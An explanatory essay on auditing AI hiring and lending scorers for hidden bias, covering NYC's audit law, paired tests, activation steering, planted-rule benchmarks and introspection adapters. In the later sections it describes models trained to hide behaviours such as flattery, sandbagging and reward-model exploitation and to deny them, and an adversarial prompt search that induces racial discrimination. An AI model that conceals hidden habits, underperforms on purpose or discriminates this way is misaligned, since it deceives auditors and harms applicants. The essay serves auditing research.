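The data behind the ratios are often poor. An audit may pool records from several employers and different kinds of jobs, the practice that hid the disparities at Pymetrics. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data, and some of the scores came from a random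 number generator, so they gave no information about the tool.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An employer can't tell what to fix from either these low ratios or the reassuring ones.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city department responsible had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

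Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still wrote of "enforcement gaps" in August 2026. But in November, the law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. It advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

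It is unclear whether the city has fined anyone under the law. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost more than $500,000. Stricter enforcement would make more impact ratios public, but employers would still need a different test to find out whether a hobby changes the score.

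### Equal decisions, different activations

The hardest case for output tests is a model that passes a good paired test but still represents the feature internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied this case in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary paper on mortgage decisions. Their main model, Gemma-3-12B, was prompted to approve or deny each application and was not fine-tuned for the task.

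They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. One had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans.

The model approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the White-named ones. It decided differently within only 22 pairs, approving just the White-named application in 12 and just the Black-named one in 10 (McNemar's test, p = 0.83). The 95% interval for the gap is roughly −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, which is fairly strong evidence that any average effect on these applications was small. The model's confidence was also about the same for both groups.

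Tripathy and Buckmann then looked at the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, where it produces its answer. At each layer l, they averaged the difference between the two versions:

μ(l) = average over pairs of [ h(l, Black name) − h(l, White name) ].

The length of this vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The difference was much smaller when both names in a pair came from the same racial group, so the vector evidently reflected something about race and not just the fact that the names differed.

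The difference vector seems to have grown between layers 24 and 46 mostly because all of the activations did. It was about 1% of their size at both layers.

To find out whether this information could affect a decision, they added multiples of the vector to the activations:

h′ = h + α·μ.

The researchers took 32 applications with White names that the model had approved and shifted the model's activations on them towards its average for applications with Black names. In layers 18 to 24, a shift of α = 40 turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. Shifting activations on denied applications with Black names towards the average for White names produced few approvals.

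Adding the difference vector in later layers had little effect, although the vector was longest there. To test whether the late vectors were just accumulated noise, the researchers added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24. With α = 10, it reversed all 32 approvals. They conclude that the model keeps a signal about race that is relevant to its decisions, but suppresses its influence before answering.

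### What could happen and what does

One objection is that a push this large puts the model in a state it would never reach by reading an application. At layer 24, the average difference between the names is about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 gives a push of about 40%. The natural size is α = 1, but the smallest push tested was α = 5. In a sense, changing the names in the paired test had already applied a push of the natural size, and it changed only 22 of 1,500 decisions.

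The comparisons meant to rule out a general disturbance are also imperfect. Vectors made from pairs of names within one racial group reversed far fewer decisions, but those vectors were shorter, and the paper doesn't describe rescaling them to the same length as the others. The vector from layer 46 was longer than the one from layer 24, which could explain why a smaller multiple of it was enough. Random vectors of the same length as the vectors being tested would be a fairer comparison.

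The results from other models are mixed. Qwen2.5-14B also made equal decisions and responded to steering, but steering mainly reversed its decisions on Black-named applications. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave less than half of its probability to the two permitted answers, which suggests that steering had mostly broken the model.

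Two other experiments don't depend on unnatural activations. In the first, another language model searched for instructions that would make Gemma deny more Black-named applicants without mentioning race. The table shows approval rates on 500 new pairs for the best instructions from each of four searches.

| Search | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% |
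| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The first two gaps are very large, but those instructions told the model to consider the applicant's name. The other two did not mention names. They asked for applicants who fit the lender's established customer profile, or told the model to be suspicious of anyone who seemed atypical. One of them still produced a gap of nearly 8 points. A lender could plausibly write a similar instruction without meaning harm, so this gap is better evidence of a practical risk than the steering.

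In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma to deny applicants with Black names while leaving its decisions on White names unchanged. Training 5,888 parameters in a single layer on 500 pairs was enough, and it cost less than a dollar. This shows that the model can easily learn to discriminate, but it is weak evidence that the model already had a hidden bias. Mateos Salles and colleagues used similarly light training to make classifiers depend on a planted date, and that result doesn't suggest the models were biased about dates beforehand.

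The fine-tuning result matters to anyone building a scorer. A developer might test a general-purpose model, find that names and hobbies make no difference, and then fine-tune it on the company's own ratings. If those ratings favour rowers, fine-tuning can teach the model to favour them too, because it can already recognise rowing. The earlier test can't show whether this has happened in the finished scorer.

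### Should auditors get more than outputs?

Tripathy and Buckmann want auditors to analyze activations and test whether a model stays fair after hostile prompting or further fine-tuning. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued more broadly in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need access to a model's internals and to information about how its developer built it. With résumé scorers, the training data could be as useful as the weights. An auditor who knew that everybody in the training data with both rowing and military service had received a low rating would know to test that pair first, out of the 19,900 pairs.

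The reply is that a paired test measures the harm itself. An applicant loses an interview because of a decision, and a difference of 1,200 units at layer 46 harms nobody if the decision stays the same. A model may also represent a feature because it is in the résumé. A scorer that processes a résumé accurately will represent the applicant's rowing as well as their degree, and the activations alone don't show that either one raises the score. Even in the steering experiments, showing that the vector mattered required counting changed decisions.

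This reply seems right for the scorer as it runs today. Most of the failures described here come from running too few output tests, or the wrong ones. An auditor can test more combinations, use the employer's real prompt and cut-off, and report each job separately without seeing the weights. Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities at Pymetrics from records of applicants and recommendations. Researchers had previously lacked permission to see those records, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring companies to give researchers access.

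The argument for examining the scorer's internals is stronger when the auditor can't list the features or combinations worth testing, or when the scorer will change after the audit. An employer who changes the prompt or retrains the scorer can also rerun the old paired tests before using the new version, which takes less work than examining the internals.

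## Do explanations and model internals show what output tests miss?

An auditor may be able to examine a scorer's written explanations for its decisions, its activations and its gradients, as well as its outputs. To test whether this extra evidence can be trusted, researchers fine-tune models to follow a hidden rule that the researchers know. We call these planted-rule models, though many papers call them model organisms. An auditor who doesn't know the rule tries to work it out, and the researchers compare the auditor's answer with the actual rule.

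### Ten decisions and a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as yes/no scorers. Each copy read short descriptions containing ten details and made one kind of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system broke policy. For cars, the details included brand, colour, condition, horsepower and price.

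Each model was trained to follow its own randomly chosen rule, which used between one and four of the ten details, so the other details were irrelevant by design. The simplest rules were like "yes if the car is used". The others were decision trees, in which a series of questions about different details leads to an answer. The researchers trained each model with LoRA on 100,000 examples and kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new examples.

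A third of the models learned to give a true reason after each decision, and another third learned to give only the decision. The rest learned to give a confident but false reason, based on details that their rule never used.

The auditor was another language model, GPT-5.1. It received ten randomly chosen descriptions with the audited model's decisions, and usually the output of one extra tool for the same ten. It then wrote down its guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 more descriptions. The auditor's accuracy is the share of these 90 for which GPT-4.1's answer matched the audited model's decision.

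One tool simply asked for a reason, by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue. The main white-box tools were:

- Gradients, which measure how far the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if the numbers that represent each word changed slightly.
- Relevance patching, or RelP, which modifies the gradient calculation to trace how much each word contributed to the answer.
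- The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers. It lists the words the model would favour if it had to answer at that point.
- Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into a small number of active "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has a short label, such as "car brand and model information".
- Circuit tracing, which maps how such features influence one another between the input and the answer.

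The table gives the auditor's average accuracy with each.

| Extra evidence | Models that give no reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
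| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models for their reasons worked better than any white-box tool when those reasons were true, but was slightly worse than having no extra evidence when they were false. For models that gave false reasons or none, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. The other three tools never added more than half a point.

Each figure has a 90% margin of error of about two points, so plain gradients do not clearly lead in any single column. But they lead in all three, and each column comes from a different set of 240 models. Gradients also showed which details the rule used much better than these accuracies suggest. For models that gave no reasons, the auditor's F1 score for naming the right details rose from 0.62 without a tool to 0.78 with RelP. Much of this improvement did not carry over to the predictions, because an auditor can know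 that price matters without knowing at what price the decision changes.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's decision on a new text X. Then

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ),

where I is the information that the tool adds about the new decision once the auditor has everything else. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on it. A white-box tool can therefore look useful in an experiment merely because nobody tried asking the model first.

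### How much did the internals really add?

A simple program with no access to the internals did about as well as the auditor with plain gradients. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that agreed with the ten known decisions, and had them vote on each new description. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. The program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and every rule was a decision tree. Even so, its accuracy suggests that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten decisions, and that better use of the outputs could replace some of the help from gradients.

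Ten decisions is also very few, and the auditor could not choose the descriptions. With only three decisions, using RelP beat using no tool by about 10 points for models that gave false reasons or no reasons. This lead shrank as the number of decisions grew.

Pando used an output test to establish which details each model relied on. It changed one detail 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted that detail as relevant if the decision changed more than 1% of the time. An auditor with enough queries could do the same. Pando therefore shows that gradients can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, but it doesn't show that they reveal rules output tests can't find. The reduction matters most when an auditor can't list the features to test, which is rare with ten labelled details but normal with a résumé.

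### Why gradients did better

Suppose a scorer adds three points for rowing and nothing for birdwatching, and a résumé mentions both. A tool that lists what the activations represent may report both hobbies equally strongly. The score's gradient should be large for "rowing" and close to zero for "birdwatching", because it depends on how the score would change.

In Pando, the gradient score for a word t is

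importance of t = ‖ ∂(L_yes − L_no) / ∂e_t ‖,

where L_yes and L_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers, e_t is the list of numbers that represents the word at the input, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. Adding up the words that describe a detail gives the importance of that detail.

Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's importance scores measured, using five two-valued details in 80 of the car models. Whether a detail was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% in plain gradients and 2% in the logit lens's scores. Which detail it was, such as brand or colour, explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores.

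One example is a model that output "yes" for used cars. Its sparse-autoencoder features had labels such as "references to the BMW brand", which described the car accurately but revealed nothing about the rule. RelP ranked the car's condition first, at 7.85, but price was close behind at 6.82, so a single text could easily have misled the auditor.

The three weaker tools may do better in other conditions. The feature dictionaries came from the original Gemma model, so they may lack features for rules learned in fine-tuning. The circuit maps were so large that the researchers had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.1 may have overlooked useful evidence in what remained. However, Claude Code spent about 25 hours searching for better combinations of tools, tried 78 versions, and improved on RelP by only one or two points.

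For a résumé scorer, one gradient calculation covers every word in the text, so nobody has to suspect rowing beforehand. But gradients can't point to a hobby that none of the résumés mentions, and they could miss a penalty for rowing that applies only in combination with military service, unless some résumé mentions both. A large gradient also doesn't show how much removing a word would change the score, because it describes the effect of tiny changes in the numbers that represent the word. An auditor would still need a paired test of whatever the gradients pointed to.

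### Earlier tests were less encouraging

Gradients are one of the feature attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), using bird photographs with planted shortcuts. They assigned the labels at random and altered every image in one class, for example by adding a watermark. A model could be accurate only by using the alteration, so nearly all of the credit should have gone to the altered area.

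None of the methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, giving the altered area an average of 69% of the credit. Spreading credit evenly would have given it 40%, because the area covered 40% of the image on average.

The researchers in that test knew where to look, but users often may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and photographs of dogs. Attribution methods could confirm that a model used a visible mark, such as the tag, if the user already suspected it. They worked less well for the blur, and sometimes highlighted a mark that the model did not use.

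The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect the problem unless they were warned about possible shortcuts. Even then, only concept activation helped, and only for visible marks. Concept activation measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines with examples.

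These results conflict with Pando's less than they seem to. Pando's auditor received a ranked list of ten named details, whereas people in the earlier study had to interpret pictures without knowing what might be wrong. In the hardest of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, the shortcut was also missing from the images being explained. A hobby is more like the hospital tag than the blur, because it appears in one place and a reader can recognise it. A modest tone throughout a résumé would be more like the blur. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the best method in a similar 2021 test on text depended on the task and the shortcut.

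### Changing a concept inside the model

Some features, such as social class, are hard to change in a text because they show in many details. One alternative is to change the concept inside the model with a steering vector, a direction in the activations that represents the concept. The mortgage study did this with race.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turn this into an audit by adapting the idea behind concept activation. Their models were prompted, not fine-tuned to score, although some had received extra training on legal, financial or medical texts. Their audit of credit decisions has six steps:

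1. Describe how the model will be used. Here, a bank asks whether each loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk.
2. State what should and should not affect the answer. Gender should not.
3. Prepare the test texts. The researchers turned 1,000 records from a German credit dataset into written profiles, with the applicant's gender given as unknown.
4. Extract a steering vector for gender. They used sentences that reflect gender stereotypes, and gave more weight to those the model itself associated strongly with women or men. They scaled the vector so that steering by −1 to 1 covered the range of associations in a separate set of sentences.
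5. Steer the model on each profile and record its answers.
6. Measure how much the answers change, and compare the result with a limit chosen in advance.

In step 5, the activations h become

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv.

Here v is the steering vector and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The middle term removes the gender signal already present, where ρ is the size of that signal relative to neutral sentences. The last term adds a chosen amount λ, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The audit then fits a straight line to the answers and uses its slope as the sensitivity score, which would be zero for a scorer that ignored gender.

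The table compares these scores with two output tests on the same profiles, one that states the applicant's gender and one that adds a strongly male or female name. The steering figures are slopes, in percentage points per unit of λ, and the output-test figures are women's average minus men's. A negative number means the model was less likely to call women a bad risk.

| Model | Steering | Steering, second vector | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
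|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | −2.15 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

Stating the gender suggested almost no bias in Llama, but steering suggested a substantial one. Using names gave a result close to steering's, which Cyberey and colleagues take as evidence that steering had found a real risk. This is the best result in the paper, because real applicants have names. But it depends heavily on which names are used. When the researchers included names slightly less tied to one sex, Llama's gap shrank from 4.26 points to 1.26. The most strongly gendered names may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to gender, such as how common they are.

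Testing with names is also an output test, so an auditor who had tried it first would have found the bias without access to the activations. Steering did give a reason to keep looking after the first output test showed little.

### Is the steering vector measuring the right thing?

The other three tasks were university admissions, medical exam questions, and criminal trials. For admissions and medicine, the output tests showed differences of less than one point for most models, and steering also found little. This matters because an audit that flagged every model would be useless.

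The trials gave less consistent results. The models decided whether to convict a defendant from a single sentence the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream white English. The race vector came from texts in the same two dialects, and a second vector came from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups. In this table, a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants, or more convictions when the model is steered towards the concept "Black".

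| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul 7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two vectors always agree on the direction of the bias, while the two output tests can disagree. But this consistency does not make the vectors accurate. When the prompt called the defendant Black, every model convicted less often, by 6 to 15 points, whereas steering indicated the opposite bias. Perhaps the models have learned to avoid open discrimination while keeping a hidden association between race and guilt. Or the vectors may partly capture informal writing, which could make a defendant sound less credible for reasons other than race. In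 either case, the steering score does not predict what these models do when a prompt states the defendant's race.

Saul 7B, a model trained on legal texts, had the largest sensitivity, but this result was also the least stable. It fell from 19.66 with the first vector to 4.62 with the second. The researchers think this is because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. An auditor applying a limit of 10 points would fail the model using the first vector and pass it using the second.

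Another check asked whether steering disturbed the rest of the credit decision. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the model's answers each other detail explained:

S_i = Var( average answer for each value of detail i ) / Var( all answers ).

Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while stating gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. This suggests that features such as credit history kept their influence. It does not show that the vector contains only gender, because a vector for any concept would leave the shares unchanged if it added the same amount to everyone's score.

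Cyberey and colleagues' scaling is safer than the very strong steering in the mortgage study, but it is based on sentences full of gender stereotypes. An ordinary loan application contains few of these, so steering to the ends of the range may still exaggerate what happens in use. A vector for social class could be a good way to look for effects that single-hobby tests miss, provided the auditor then found real résumé details that produced them.

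### Choosing irrelevant features from a list

Steering requires the auditor to name a concept. With sparse autoencoders, an auditor can instead look through the features that affect a decision and pick out those that shouldn't. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" introduces SHIFT, a method for making a classifier rely less on irrelevant information. The paper tests it on a classifier trained on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, all of the professors were men and all of the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as the profession did. SHIFT estimates which of the model's internal features most influence the classifier's answer. A person looks at the texts that activate each one and switches off those they judge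 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that respond to female pronouns. On biographies that included both sexes in both professions, the edited classifier depended much less on gender and was much more accurate.

Sparse autoencoders worked so well here but added nothing in Pando, where the task was quite different. Gender is a broad concept that language models learn in pretraining, so the dictionary already had features for it, and SHIFT's user only had to recognise them as irrelevant. Pando's auditor had to work out which of ten ordinary details a new rule used, and often a threshold as well. A feature labelled "car brand" is active whenever the text names a brand, so it can't show whether the rule uses that detail.

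The person using SHIFT also had an easier judgment to make than an employer would, because pronouns obviously have nothing to do with being a professor. On a résumé, a feature for team sports might respond to both a hobby and evidence of leadership, and switching it off would remove both. Rowing probably falls between the two experiments, since a dictionary may well have a feature for sport or boats but not one that separates rowing as a hobby from coaching rowing as a job.

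### Can a model report what it has learned?

Pando's true explanations were useful because the researchers had trained the models to give them. A developer can't train a model to do this without already knowing the rule. But an employer would want a scorer to describe a rule it had learned only from rated examples.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something similar with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character had a random weight ω between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher total

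ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₅a₅,

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's normalised attribute values. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character and never showed them the weights.

They then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats does not explain the fine-tuned models' correlations.

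After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for choices the models had not been fine-tuned on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

These results are impressive, but the models' ratings are not accurate enough to replace a test. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, a model would correctly identify whether an attribute counted for or against an option about two thirds of the time at a correlation of 0.54, and about three quarters of the time at 0.74. The experiment also gave the models five attributes to rate, so it does not show that a scorer would mention rowing without being asked about it. The search for uncited factors in loan and hiring decisions found that models don't reliably mention such influences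 in their written reasoning.

### Training a model to describe its hidden habits

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, each with a known habit. Some always chose the cheapest home, which is much like a scorer's shortcut. They then trained a single LoRA correction, the introspection adapter, on all the copies. When attached to any copy, it should make the model describe its habit when asked a question such as "do you have any unusual characteristics?" A second round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

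The main test used models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or arguing against AI regulation. The models were also trained not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates each model, makes up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

The agent succeeded about 37% of the time when it could only chat with the model. Tools that generated many varied prompts raised this above 50%. The best existing white-box tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 44%. With the introspection adapter, the agent reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, which used only outputs.

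Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent much. The agent sometimes used a tool only a few times, followed false leads, or mistook the hidden behaviour for an ordinary quirk. This is another reason for caution about Pando's negative results, which depend partly on how well GPT-5.1 could use each tool.

The adapter worked less well on a model that had 52 related habits, all meant to exploit the preferences of reward models. Over 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. They never disclosed that the overall aim was a high reward score. Similarly, a résumé scorer's explanations might reveal that it favours rowing and skiing but not that it favours wealthy applicants.

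False reports are the more serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that deliberately performed below their ability. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers reported this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models without it. A single report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model behaves this way, which would raise an auditor's initial estimate of 10% to only about 19%. When applied to models without any of the trained habits, the adapter tends to falsely report habits from its training examples.

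The method is much better at finding the kinds of habit it was trained on. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, adapters trained on seven kinds of habit correctly described new habits of the same kinds in 64.4% of answers, but were correct in only about 10% on AuditBench. Training an adapter for résumé scorers would probably require many models deliberately trained to rely on hobbies, schools and other shortcuts. That would be expensive, but the same adapter could then check every scorer built on the same base model. A scorer with a numeric output head would need its text output restored before it could answer questions.

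### Do the results depend on how the test models were made?

A planted rule is a useful test only if tools find it about as easily as they would find one that a model had picked up by accident. AuditBench suggests that how easily they find it depends heavily on how it was planted. Before training to hide their behaviour, models that had learned it from example conversations admitted it in about 9% of answers, compared with about 51% for models that had learned it from invented documents describing it. The models trained on documents were also easier to audit after the training to hide it. A scorer learns from rated examples, which is closer to learning from conversations, the harder case to audit.

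Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that planting a rule can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. They retrained 80 of Pando's car models on the same rules, replacing ordinary supervised fine-tuning with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The original models scored about 86% as high as Gemma on a test of chat quality, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. Retraining largely fixed both problems.

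The researchers then repeated Pando's audit with nine tools. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, and recovery explained about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. The training method may therefore account for some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando. But this is a correlation across models, and it does not show that the logit lens would beat a good output test on the retrained models.

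Wang and colleagues also planted three new biases in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice medical questions. One set of models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favoured low doses for Asian patients. The models were trained only on which answer to choose, not how to explain it. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers from each of 163 models, asked further questions, and received a score from 1 to 5 for its description of the bias.

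White-box tools helped with some biases more than others. For race, all three tools the researchers tried improved the auditor's score: sparse autoencoders, a relative of the logit lens, and steering the model towards honesty. For age, honesty steering lowered the score by 0.21 points, so an evaluation that tested only one of these biases could have been misleading about steering.

The auditor did better with outputs alone when the model mentioned the bias more often in its step-by-step reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79). As in Pando, outputs were most informative when the model's explanations revealed the rule.

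Wang and colleagues recommend planting rules with DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · trained weights.

In one of their age-bias models, setting q to 0.8 kept the bias as strong as before while recovering some of the lost medical accuracy. The bias became too weak to use when q was below about 0.6.

They judge a model's realism by how closely it resembles the original chatbot. That makes sense for studying general-purpose assistants, but a résumé scorer may have had only supervised fine-tuning on thousands of ratings. It could easily have lost some of its ability to chat or explain itself, as Pando's original models did. Pando's original models may therefore be more realistic than the repaired ones for studying this kind of scorer.

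## After a fix, how can you tell that the dependence is gone?

An employer who finds that a scorer rewards rowing will probably fix it and then repeat the paired test. The test can show no effect even if the scorer still favours rowers, because some fixes guarantee that result whatever the scorer has learned.

### Why deleting the line may not help

Retraining the scorer on résumés with every mention of rowing deleted, and deleting the same lines from new applications, may not remove the dependence, because other text can carry the same information. A paired test on rowing will find no effect either way, because the two versions of each résumé are identical once the line is gone.

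Suppose that in the rowing example, 80% of rowers also list membership of the Riverside Club, and nobody else does. Membership has no link to competence except through rowing. It appears on the résumés of 24% of competent applicants and 8% of the others, so it multiplies the odds of competence by 3, as rowing did. The best scorer without access to rowing will use club membership instead.

| Evidence | Applicant | Score before deletion | Score after deletion and retraining |
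|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Rower, club member | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Good | Rower, not a member | 92.3 | 76.8 |
| Good | Does not row | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| Weak | Rower, club member | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Weak | Rower, not a member | 42.9 | 17.1 |
| Weak | Does not row | 16.3 | 17.1 |

At a cut-off of 80, 104 of every 1,000 applicants now pass instead of 130, and all of those who pass are still rowers. The gap between the average scores of rowers and other applicants falls only from 31.3 points to 26.5. It would be 11.3 points if the scorer used only the evidence.

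Before the repair, when the scorer still had access to information about rowing, a rower got the same score with or without the club membership, so the employer would not have found a problem by testing the membership then. The scorer began to depend on the membership only after retraining. An auditor therefore has to test correlated features on the repaired scorer, even if they passed before.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much information about gender remained in 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy after they removed explicit signs of it. They trained a model to predict each applicant's gender from embeddings of the text, which are long lists of numbers that summarise it. The AUC was 99.6% with the original text and 81.2% after they replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender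 with neutral wording. (AUC is the chance that the model rates a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man, so guessing gives 50%.) The Singapore résumés similarly contained clues to sex even without a name.

Another kind of repair averages scores instead of changing the text being scored. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes combining a model's predictions over edited versions of a text. In the simplest case, every résumé gets the average of its score with rowing and its score without it, so adding rowing can't change the result. The user has to know the shortcut and its possible values in advance, so this repair would not remove the club's effect on the score.

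Checks of a model's internals can mislead too. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a training penalty on a concept can stop applying because the concept moves to a new direction in the activations, disappears, or becomes nonlinear. An auditor who examined only the old direction could wrongly conclude that the concept was gone when it had moved.

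### A good repair can make some decisions worse

A repair can harm some applicants even if it doesn't make the scorer rely more on other features. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this with a simplified linear model in which each feature has a strength. The scorer judges an applicant correctly if the strengths pointing to the right answer outweigh those pointing to the wrong one.

Suppose a scorer adds a feature's strength when an applicant has the feature and subtracts it when they don't. Qualifications have a strength of 2, rowing 2.5 and a famous school 1. A qualified applicant who attended the school but doesn't row gets 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 and passes. Once the employer removes the effect of the school, the same applicant gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and fails. A qualified applicant who neither rows nor attended the school fails both before and after the change, but their total rises from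 −1.5 to −0.5.

In this model, accuracy for the worst-off group never falls as the developer removes more shortcuts, although accuracy for other groups can. Alavi found the same pattern in image classifiers. A worse result for one group therefore doesn't prove that a fix was a mistake, and an auditor should compare results for every combination of the known features.

### One reward model, four outcomes

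Checking a repair is harder when the score is used to train another model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies repairs that estimate how much one feature, such as length, contributes to a reward model's score and then subtract that contribution. It compares a chatbot trained with the repaired score to one trained with the original, and classifies the repair by how the two chatbots differ.

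| True quality of the answers | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that a successful repair, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection can produce identical results on a fixed set of audit answers. This holds for every measure computed from those answers, including accuracy at choosing the better answer and correlation with length, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each answer.

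The proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three, and the repair removes length:

original score = length + confidence + quality

repaired score = confidence + quality.

At the optimum, training again weights each answer by e^(score/β), where β is the penalty for drift. Suppose the three features follow a joint normal distribution in the original chatbot's answers, each with a variance of 1, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality. Removing length from the score then changes the trained chatbot's averages as follows:

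change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence)/β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality)/β.

Rewarding length also rewards whatever correlates with length in the chatbot's answers, and the repair removes this extra reward. With β = 1, the outcome is different for each of the four starting chatbots.

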